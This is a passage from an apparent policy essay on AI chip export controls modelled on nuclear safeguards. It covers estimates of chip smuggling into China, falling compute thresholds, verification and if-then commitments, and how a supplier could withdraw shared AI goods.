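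That gap may narrow. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Huawei expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This costs more and takes more electricity, but China has cheap power and subsidises its chips.

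The United States has also sold China weaker chips legally. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100s, when Washington restricted it in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. A government that wants its own chip industry may not see permission to buy foreign chips as much of a reward.

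### Chips that get through anyway

Exporters have lost track of large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China (90 per cent confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimates this figure in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false or unproven allegations and for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each appears to handle. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, close enough to give the estimate some support, although both methods draw on some of the same cases.

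The weakest number is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI estimates it at 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The implied total is eight times as large at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

Other evidence also points to smuggling on a large scale, without settling how large:

- The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) based this partly on 132 listings for controlled chips in three Chinese online marketplaces.
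- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but it covers most of another year.

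Serial numbers help only if somebody checks them honestly. American prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of routing $510 million worth of servers to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes allegations that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and an Nvidia audit could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening.

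A Chinese company could also rent restricted chips abroad, which was generally legal until late 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports a projection that rented capacity alone would reach a quarter of the total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

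In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to this trade. The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes. It requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The computing-power limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

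The rule could remove much of China's supply, but it depends on knowing who the customer is. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies at least two Chinese-owned buyers in California.

### A threshold that keeps falling

Better enforcement would not deal with the main difference between chips and uranium. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of the same ability with less computation, through better algorithms and better use of data. If these improvements divide the compute needed for a fixed capability by r each year, then a capability that takes C operations today will take this many after t years:

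C / r^t

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, a scale American rules have used to identify frontier models. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer will need 3.7 × 10^24 operations three years later. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the developer will need only 4.6 × 10^23.

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. Epoch AI's 2024 research on language models found the same central figure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or r from about 5.3 down to 1.8. A value of r = 6 lies just outside that range.

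The table converts these rates into numbers of chips. It assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, that training runs at 40 per cent of this speed, and that a run lasts 90 days. At the start, the 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s.

| Yearly reduction factor (r) | Halving time | Operations needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
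| 2.8 | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 5.3 | 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 220 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

Modest differences in r lead to large ones after three years, when the estimates range from 150 to 5,400 chips. The true range may be wider, because Epoch AI's study measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular skill, such as breaking into a network, could fall faster or more slowly. A developer that follows others can also use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Egan notes that this takes a fraction of the compute, so r may be higher for followers than for leaders.

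Even the slowest rate in the table has no nuclear equivalent. If the significant quantity had shrunk by a factor of three each year, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 would have become less than one kilogram after three years and about 34 grams after six. Inspectors would eventually have had to watch every hospital and university laboratory that handled uranium.

Chip regulators would have the same problem if they tried to keep up. At r = 3, they would have to lower the limit from 32,000 H100s to about 44 after six years, or as many as five or six servers hold. Under the new American limit on remote access, a company renting 750 H100s for 90 days could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would come within that limit in about three and a half years.

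World chip production is also rising. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Combined with r = 2.8, this means each year's new chips could train about seven times as many models of a fixed capability as the previous year's. If smugglers diverted a constant share each year, the number of such models their chips could train would grow just as fast. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate could already support about 20 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations each, if their scattered owners pooled them, and the chips could then be reused for more runs.

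### What still takes many chips

Supporters of chip controls reply that chips still matter even as costs fall. Egan argues that training the most advanced models keeps requiring exponentially more compute, even as last year's models become cheap to match. Developers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms and to serve their customers. When algorithms improve, a company with ten times as many chips as a rival can use the same methods to build a better model.

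Chinese developers' complaints support this reply. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The Hudson Institute reports that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also described limited access to chips. Smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and few buyers would pay that if domestic chips were as good.

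How much time a supplier gains depends on how many chips the recipient can still get. Suppose that a leader has just trained a model with k times as much compute as a rival can use. If the rival's own compute grows by a factor h each year, and it has access to the same improvements in algorithms, it will match that model after this many years:

t = ln k / ln(rh)

With k = 10, r = 2.8 and h = 2.5, the rival needs about 14 months. If controls stop the rival's compute from growing at all, h is 1 and the delay rises to about 27 months, which gives the leader about one more year. The best Chinese open-weight models have trailed the frontier by only about four to seven months, according to the estimates in the previous section. So either their developers have more compute than the example assumes, or copying and distillation have made up for the shortage.

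The extra time matters most when the advantage comes from being ahead. The AI Frontiers article notes that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI's strategic value depends on its performance. A country held a year behind in AI may be at a lasting military or commercial disadvantage, even though it eventually gets every capability the leader had. But some harms do not depend on who is ahead. A model that can help someone attack a power grid remains dangerous when better models exist, unless defenders have used the delay to fix the weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues say compute controls affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does, and want governments to use the delay to build defences.

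Chips also limit the scale at which AI can be used. A trained model needs far less compute to run than it took to train, and a criminal group might need only a few copies. But a government that wants AI to monitor millions of people or do the work of a large civil service needs many chips running continuously, and efficiency gains may lead it to want more. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute, which would make chip controls less effective against them.

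Chip control can therefore delay a government that has to keep buying chips, make its programme more expensive and limit how widely it uses AI. It cannot keep a given capability scarce, so it offers much less leverage over a government that wants one particular capability and can wait a few years for it.

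## What recipients would promise and how it could be checked

Controlling chips gives a supplier time, but longer-lasting restraint requires a promise from the recipient and a way to tell when the recipient breaks it. India's promise about the CIRUS reactor was too vague, and no inspectors checked whether India kept it. The safeguards agreements that the IAEA later signed with governments rely on something inspectors can measure.

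### How inspectors check a nuclear promise

"Peaceful use" describes a government's purpose, which no instrument can measure. Under safeguards, the government declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, and inspectors check that the material is still there. According to Krawec (2026), *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the operator of each facility must measure all its nuclear material and list the type, amount, form and exact location, along with any changes since the last report. The IAEA then compares these lists with what its inspectors find.

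The comparison uses a simple sum, the material balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105 kilograms left, but the operator measures 104.8:

100 + 20 − 15 − 104.8 = 0.2 kg

The missing 0.2 kilograms could reflect measurement error, or material that stuck to pipes or left with the waste, so it does not prove that anyone stole plutonium. Inspectors therefore estimate how likely measurement error alone is to produce a gap that large. If the combined standard error of the four figures is 0.15 kilograms, a shortfall of at least 0.2 kilograms would appear by chance about 9 per cent of the time, which is little cause for alarm. If the standard error is 0.05 kilograms, chance would produce such a shortfall only about 3 times in 100,000. In that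 case, inspectors would recheck the records, measure the material again and ask the operator for an explanation.

Large plants are harder to check. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kilograms, ten times the agency's significant quantity, without inspectors detecting the loss from the material balance. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and calculate the balance more than once a year.

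If the operator has no good explanation, the inspectors report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member state.

The sum also covers only declared material. A government that enriches undeclared uranium at a secret site can still have a perfect balance at its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were regularly checking its declared material. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency's inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations.

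The IAEA now compares what a government reports with what inspectors collect and what the agency learns from public sources or other governments. Krawec describes a database that twice a day gathers news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts for analysts to sort by country. A government that hides a plant from inspectors may still leave traces in its purchases or its scientists' publications.

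Accurate inspection was not enough to preserve the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors, and in return other governments agreed to lift sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA's reports showed Iran complying. Iran kept to the limits at first, then began to exceed them as American sanctions tightened. Inspections let the United States check Iran's compliance but gave Iran no way to enforce American commitments.

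### The missing "weapons-grade" line

Negotiators have to decide what an AI promise forbids before inspectors can check it. Hatz, in the Uppsala University series *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, argues that this is the hardest part of the nuclear bargain to copy. A supplier that trades access for limits on dangerous uses has to know which uses are dangerous, and AI has no obvious equivalent to "weapons-grade". The series adds that verifying an advanced model's safety is very difficult. A supplier therefore cannot easily certify one model as civilian and withhold another.

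Writers disagree about how clear the line between peaceful and military nuclear technology ever was. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that it is a hard line, because a power station can operate without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium. That is true of most power stations, but some use fuel made with plutonium, and SAFARI and some other research reactors burned bomb-grade uranium.

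Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA writing for Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen, replies that most nuclear crises were disputes about where the line lay. In her account, the thresholds came from political, legal and technical negotiations rather than from the technology itself. On this view, AI may lack a line mainly because nobody has negotiated one.

Röhrlich is right about how governments drew the nuclear line, but they could base it on a stable measure. They could settle on 20 per cent as the limit for low-enriched uranium because any competent laboratory can measure a sample's enrichment, and 20 per cent enrichment means the same today as it did in 1960. AI also has measurable quantities, such as the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, but any limit based on them soon goes out of date as training methods improve.

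### Promises tied to what a model can do

The Uppsala series suggests drawing the line at capabilities instead. Under an if-then commitment, a developer must take specified precautions if tests show that a model has reached a capability agreed in advance, and may otherwise continue its work. Karnofsky (2024), who helped develop the idea, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. His main example is an AI model that can guide a novice through making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The developer may release the model only in a form from which determined users cannot extract such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it must delay release or further development.

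Such a commitment could appeal to governments that expect dangerous models soon, because it would put precautions in place in time. It could also appeal to governments that doubt such models will ever exist, because they would be promising little more than to run tests. That would help a supplier seeking agreement from recipients who consider AI's catastrophic risks remote and their own shortage of chips urgent.

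It is hard to tell when a model has reached the trigger. The ideal test would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can instead run a laboratory study with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or give the model a written biology test, which is quick but much easier than the real task. If the model fails the written test, it is probably far from the trigger. Passing doesn't establish whether it is close, so the developer must then either run a harder study or take the precautions anyway.

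Tests can also understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, and do much better for someone more skilled. It may do well because it memorised similar questions during training. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the precautions begin when tests suggest a model is near the trigger.

By 2026 developers were applying this idea to their own products, announcing when a model had crossed a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This answers part of the Uppsala objection, since it shows that people can draw a usable line without an equivalent of uranium enrichment. But the company that builds the model also defines the threshold, chooses the tests and announces the result. A nuclear plant's operator measures its own material too, but inspectors repeat the measurements and apply a definition that the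 operator did not write. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute provide some outside scrutiny, though no treaty gives them the right to inspect a foreign developer.

Thresholds also differ between companies. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a framework with its own levels and terms, and Google DeepMind's did not yet specify which precautions each level would require. These frameworks are voluntary, so a company can rewrite its own at any time. An international bargain would need one definition of the thresholds that the recipient and the supplier both accept, and tests that neither controls alone.

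If-then commitments also mostly bind the wrong party for a bargain that trades access for restraint. They restrict whoever develops frontier models, which is usually the supplier or a company in its territory. A typical recipient has no such model to test. It could promise to store the weights it receives securely and to keep the model's protections in place. If it trains the model further, it would also have to submit the altered version for new tests, because the training could push the model over the threshold.

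### Which AI promises could be checked

Some of the promises in the table leave an inspector much more evidence than others. No government has yet tried to enforce them together under an international agreement, so the entries are judgements about what would be possible.

| The recipient promises to | What inspectors could examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips at declared sites | Sales records, serial numbers, counts in data centres | Chips at undeclared sites |
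| Avoid or report large training runs | How chips are used, electricity consumption, staff interviews | Work divided among many small sites |
| Store model weights securely | Access controls, logs, attempted break-ins by hired testers | A copy that someone has already made |
| Screen the customers of its data centres | Identity checks and samples of accounts | Front companies with convincing papers |
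| Use AI only for peaceful purposes | Very little, unless the supplier hosts the model | Most misuse |

The promise about chips is the closest to nuclear accounting. An inspector can add new deliveries to the opening stock, subtract chips the recipient has sold or scrapped, and compare the result with a count. The two figures should match exactly, because chips are counted in whole units. Krawec imagines "hardware inventory reports", in which developers or data-centre operators would confidentially list their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, as governments do in their nuclear declarations. But an inventory, like the material balance, covers only what has been declared, and smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips to places where no supplier was counting them.

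Material accounting does not work for model weights. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors would instead have to judge how well the recipient guards the file. They could confirm that few people have access and that the system logs every transfer, but they could not rule out that a copy exists elsewhere.

Customer screening matters when a recipient rents out computing capacity. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes that governments set compute thresholds for training powerful models, restrict who can use a finished model, what they can request and at what scale, and require checks on who accesses frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get around all of these controls than one or two. The paper adds that the controls work only if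 allies adopt them together, because separate national rules leave gaps between jurisdictions.

If three independent checks each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. Compared with a single check, this would nearly double p, the chance of detection in the earlier condition for keeping a promise, and so nearly double the largest gain that the threat of expulsion could deter. But real checks overlap. A front company with good papers might pass both the chip seller's check and the cloud provider's, which would leave the combined chance of detection closer to 40 per cent than to 78.

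### Why a chip count does not reveal use

Suppose a recipient promises not to train any model with more than 10^24 operations, and declares a data centre with 1,000 H100 chips for hospitals and tax offices. At the training speed assumed in the previous section, those chips could complete a forbidden run in about 29 days. Inspectors who only counted the chips before and after the run would miss it, because they would find 1,000 both times.

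An enrichment plant presents a similar problem, but inspectors there can tell what the plant has done by measuring how enriched the uranium is. A chip keeps no comparable record of its past calculations. A data centre's electricity use shows that its chips were busy, but they would also be busy if they were answering questions from the public.

Inspectors need to observe how a recipient uses its chips as well as how many it has. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas a finished model can serve each user from a small group of chips, so heavy traffic between chips suggests training. This sign has become less reliable as developers adopt training methods in which a model produces huge numbers of trial answers, because much of that work looks like ordinary use.

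*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how much checking such a promise might take. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. The proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, which is above the proposed limit. Member governments could still use existing AI, and the coalition could attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, so this agreement would also exchange access for restraint.

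To track use, the agreement would forbid anyone to hold more computing power than that of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit in two typical servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored group of chips could therefore do some training that requires approval, but would need years to complete a banned run.

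The coalition would use supply-chain records, intelligence, electricity monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblower reports to search for hidden chips. It would also have to restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise make models trained within the 10^24 limit more capable every year. Inspectors would enforce these restrictions partly by interviewing researchers.

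Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their plan, and that inspection could leak sensitive information. The plan demands far more than Chips for Peace. It would affect many universities and medium-sized companies, whereas O'Keefe designed Chips for Peace to leave most AI work alone. A country that wants AI for public services might accept inspectors in one national data centre, but it would probably need a very large benefit before letting them question its computer scientists.

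### From Baker's proposal to working methods

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) made an early case that governments could check AI promises through chips. According to Hatz's review, Baker compared the successes and failures of nuclear verification and concluded that verifying AI treaties could become about as manageable as problems inspectors had already handled. This would require treaties to focus on things inspectors can verify, above all chips, and governments to develop the technical methods and institutions in advance.

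Hatz also describes a proposal by Hickey (2024), based on the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Hickey wants designers to make permitted AI systems technically easier to tell apart from restricted ones. If a recipient's data centre contained equipment that could run models but not efficiently train large ones, inspectors could learn much more from a visit than they can now from counting general-purpose chips.

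Researchers have since worked on chips that record their own activity. CNAS (2024) discusses hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into data-centre chips for security or governance. Related mechanisms are already common. Apple uses one to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A similar feature could issue a signed record of how much computation a group of chips had done together.

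These precedents show that the basic technology exists, but using it for arms control is harder. Google's mechanism protects chips on behalf of the company that owns them. An inspector would need one that still reported accurately when the owner was a government with skilled engineers, physical possession of the chip and years to tamper with it. The iPhone's restrictions also work against the owner, but few iPhone owners have the resources of a national laboratory.

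By 2025 researchers had not removed the need for people on site. A study that year by Baker and colleagues, cited by Krawec, considers tamper-proof chips, human inspectors and cryptographic signatures that show whether data are genuine. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant chips, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to data centres until such chips exist. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is a precedent for such access, as it let American and Soviet inspectors keep a permanent watch on some of each other's facilities.

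In 2026 Krawec assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools for use in AI. Three of her ratings suggest that the easiest tools to introduce would reveal the least. A public database of AI news, patents and chip shipments rates high for feasibility because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers rate medium. The hardware inventory, the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting, rates low because it needs an international body with the power to demand it. Krawec also notes that no formal standards exist for verifying AI development, so inspectors would currently have no agreed test for compliance.

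Commercial secrecy may be as much of an obstacle to verification as technology. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed the programme. Inspectors who can tell what a chip is calculating might also learn how a company trains its models. A recipient would also worry if the supplier's inspectors could see its tax records or hospital data.

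### One agency to promote and police

An AI body modeled on the IAEA would help countries use AI and also check that they kept their promises. American officials saw a conflict between these tasks while they were still preparing the IAEA's Statute. An agency that promotes nuclear energy has a reason to play down the dangers. Its inspectors would embarrass their own colleagues if they found that a government had misused equipment the agency helped it obtain. The United States separated the tasks at home in 1974, when Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety regulation to its own agency.

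The agency's governing board decides whether to refer a country to the Security Council. By Wasil and colleagues' count, 13 of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, many of which sell reactors or fuel. An AI body with seats for the leading AI states would likewise let governments that make or sell AI vote on whether a major customer had broken the rules.

The defence of the double task is that promotion makes governments more willing to cooperate with inspection. Under safeguards, a government must spend money and give up some privacy, and if it has no nuclear weapons, it gets no matching inspection of the great powers' arsenals in return. Help with medicine, farming or electricity gives it a reason to accept the arrangement. Wasil and colleagues observe that the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons also supports peaceful chemistry, and they recommend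 similar incentives for AI. Röhrlich's history gives the defence some support, since governments adopted the instruments they would agree to rather than the most foolproof ones.

The United States and Russia accepted inspections under the START treaties without any aid programme, because each side gained limits on the other's weapons. Two leading AI powers might likewise agree to inspect each other without aid. In most proposals for sharing AI, however, the recipient accepts more restraint than it gets in return, so it would need some other benefit to agree to inspection.

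It is unclear how much cooperation the IAEA has gained by offering help. Krawec describes technical assistance as something members receive in exchange for good standing and compliance with safeguards. Yet Pakistan receives it without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors. Brown and Kaplow's findings on fuel-cycle aid suggest that some kinds of help may even make the inspectors' job harder.

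Harry Law and Lewis Ho examine this dual mandate as a possible model for AI. Hatz's review places them among writers who think copying any single institution would be inappropriate and who stress that fast-changing software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the model more firmly in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The difficulty of monitoring software also weakens the defence of the dual mandate, because help that persuades a government to admit inspectors is much less useful if they cannot see what they came to check.

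An AI body could reduce the conflict between inspection and assistance by giving each its own staff and assured budget. Inspectors would then not depend on the success of aid projects, and donors could not quietly underfund the assistance that recipients joined to get. The body would also need a rule, agreed in advance, that a serious breach suspends assistance, so that the staff who run a project do not decide whether to overlook it.

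The kind of help also affects how easily its use can be checked. If the body gave a country chips, it would have to track them and find out how the country used them. Checking would be easier if the body ran a shared data centre and allotted time to members, because it would know how much computing each member used and could require approval for large training runs. But the body would then both supply the computing and inspect its use, and members would have to trust it with their data.

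## Copying, open release and taking back what was shared

When a recipient breaks its promise, a supplier can refuse the next delivery, but it may also want back what it has already sent. The United States and Russia have taken back several tonnes of the highly enriched uranium they exported for research reactors. This took decades and depended on governments agreeing to return the fuel. An AI supplier could withdraw some goods within minutes but could never recover others.

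### The uranium that went home

American law requires any nuclear cooperation agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if that country explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office for Congress, describes this requirement.

The same audit found that in 1993, after Congress asked for an account, federal agencies could confirm the location of only 1,160 kilograms of the roughly 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium they believed the United States had exported. The agreements did not require partners to report their stocks regularly, and American officials had arranged yearly reconciliations with only five of them. The export total is also uncertain, since Nuclear Engineering International puts it at more than 25 tons.

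The recovery programmes relied on consent, and their main aim was to keep bomb material away from terrorists. Taking fuel from a working reactor usually means designing a replacement fuel first. Low-enriched uranium contains less uranium-235 per kilogram, so engineers must fit more uranium into the same space to get the same performance. The US Department of Energy has worked on replacement fuels since 1978.

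*111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), shows how slow a single conversion project can be. NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, spent about ten years with Kyoto University converting two small reactor cores used for research and training. The cores needed a new fuel made of uranium and molybdenum. A South Korean institute helped turn the alloy into powder, and a French company pressed the powder and scaled up production.

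The figure of 111 includes reactors that closed. Between April 2009 and December 2013, as part of a drive to secure vulnerable material, the department aimed to convert 34 foreign reactors and counted 23 successes. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) lists 16 of those 23 as shut down rather than converted. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) still counted 74 civilian research reactors that used highly enriched fuel or planned to, eight of them in the United States.

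A dedicated programme began returning American-origin fuel in 1996. *U.S.-Origin Nuclear Material Removal Program* (Galan and Jackson, 2017) reports 79 shipments from 32 countries by early 2017, containing 1,340 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That is about 8 per cent of GAO's export figure, although a separate programme also recovered some American material. From 2016 rich countries paid $9,000 per kilogram of highly enriched fuel and at least $200,000 per shipment, while the United States paid for poorer countries. Some reactor operators put off shipments to delay the expense.

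Returning Soviet-supplied fuel took more diplomacy. The United States, Russia and the IAEA began talks in 1999, and in 2000 the agency wrote to ask 16 countries whether they would send spent fuel back. Fourteen agreed. *Current Status of the Russian Research Reactor Fuel Return Program* (Bolshinsky, Dewes and colleagues, 2019) reports that by October 2019 the programme had returned almost 2,300 kilograms and cleared twelve countries completely. But a return programme that depends on consent will tend to miss the recipients a supplier worries about most. China did not reply, and evidently neither did North Korea, the only other country on the list that sent nothing back. About 42 kilograms of Russian-origin uranium remained in North Korea's used fuel.

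The work was also expensive. During the 2009–2013 drive, the department spent $531 million to remove or dispose of 1,616 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, or about $330,000 per kilogram. For the following years, it planned to spend $517 million on 1,029 kilograms. That would raise the cost to about $500,000 per kilogram, probably because the easier material had gone first.

In May 2026 NNSA (2026) reported that it had "removed or confirmed the disposition of" more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996. That total can include material that other countries disposed of themselves. In 2015 GAO refused to credit the Department of Energy with 1,352 kilograms that Britain and Japan had diluted, because most of the work was many years old and the American role was unclear. World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from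 Venezuela* gives an IAEA figure of over 6,930 kilograms for uranium alone.

The Venezuelan operation shows how quickly nuclear material can be removed when everyone cooperates. The RV-1 reactor near Caracas stopped working in 1991, leaving 13.5 kilograms of American and British uranium enriched above 20 per cent. The fuel sat idle for 35 years until 2026, when a team removed it less than six weeks after first visiting the site. Venezuelan soldiers guarded the 100-mile drive to port, and a specialised British ship carried the uranium to the United States.

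In 2011 about 12,400 kilograms of the exported uranium did not qualify for return. Most of it was in German, French and Japanese reactor fuel that the United States had no way to dispose of, and American officials considered it well protected where it was.

### What stayed in people's heads

Argonne's school for foreign nuclear scientists opened in March 1955 with 40 students from 20 countries, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *International School focused on peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). The United States could not take back what the students learned there through any later agreement.

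The Tehran research reactor sat idle for nearly a decade because Iran had too few people able to run it, according to Brookings' *Sixty Years of Atoms for Peace and Iran's Nuclear Program*. In the 1970s Iran gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $20 million to train nuclear scientists. Ali Vaez, an analyst interviewed in WILL's *Born In The USA*, says most of those who returned and began running the programme had studied there. When the United States broke with Iran after the 1979 revolution, it could stop supplying fuel, but Iran still had its engineers.

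GAO's *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much closer such training brought other countries to a bomb, partly because the intentions of the students and their governments could not be established. A supplier therefore has to decide whether to teach before it can know the result, and it cannot undo the teaching afterwards.

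### What an AI supplier could withdraw

The table ranks AI goods from easiest to hardest to withdraw. The share of the benefit that survives expulsion, s in the earlier condition for keeping a promise, rises down the table. Expertise and weights could go in either order, because knowledge of training methods goes out of date but a skilled team can keep learning.

| What the supplier shared | How it withdraws it | How soon | What the recipient keeps |
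|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Closes the account | Minutes | Past answers and software built around the model |
| Hosted compute | Stops the customer's work | Minutes to days | Data and models already copied elsewhere |
| Exported chips | Ends sales, repairs and updates | Years | Working chips |
| Model weights | Has no reliable method | Never | The whole model |
| Expertise | Recalls its staff and stops teaching | Days for staff, never for knowledge | Everything people learned |

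A supplier can close an account quickly, but it may take longer to find the right one. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. In the same month it stopped serving companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other excluded countries. When a supplier cuts off a customer that has adapted a hosted model to its own needs, the customer usually loses the adapted version too, because it is stored on the supplier's machines.

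Customers of hosted compute can keep more of their data if they get some warning. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. By then, seven weeks after the first report, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings. A government that trains a model on rented chips could likewise download the weights before its supplier cuts off access.

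Sastry and colleagues consider hardware easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because a supplier can exclude people from using it. A supplier can certainly do this before delivery, but afterwards it needs to know where the chips are, which proved difficult when Nvidia audited Megaspeed. American officials had similar trouble with exported uranium in 1993. An expelled country can keep using the chips it has until they wear out or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

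### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would give suppliers some of the information they lack. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds puts the chip no further away than this:

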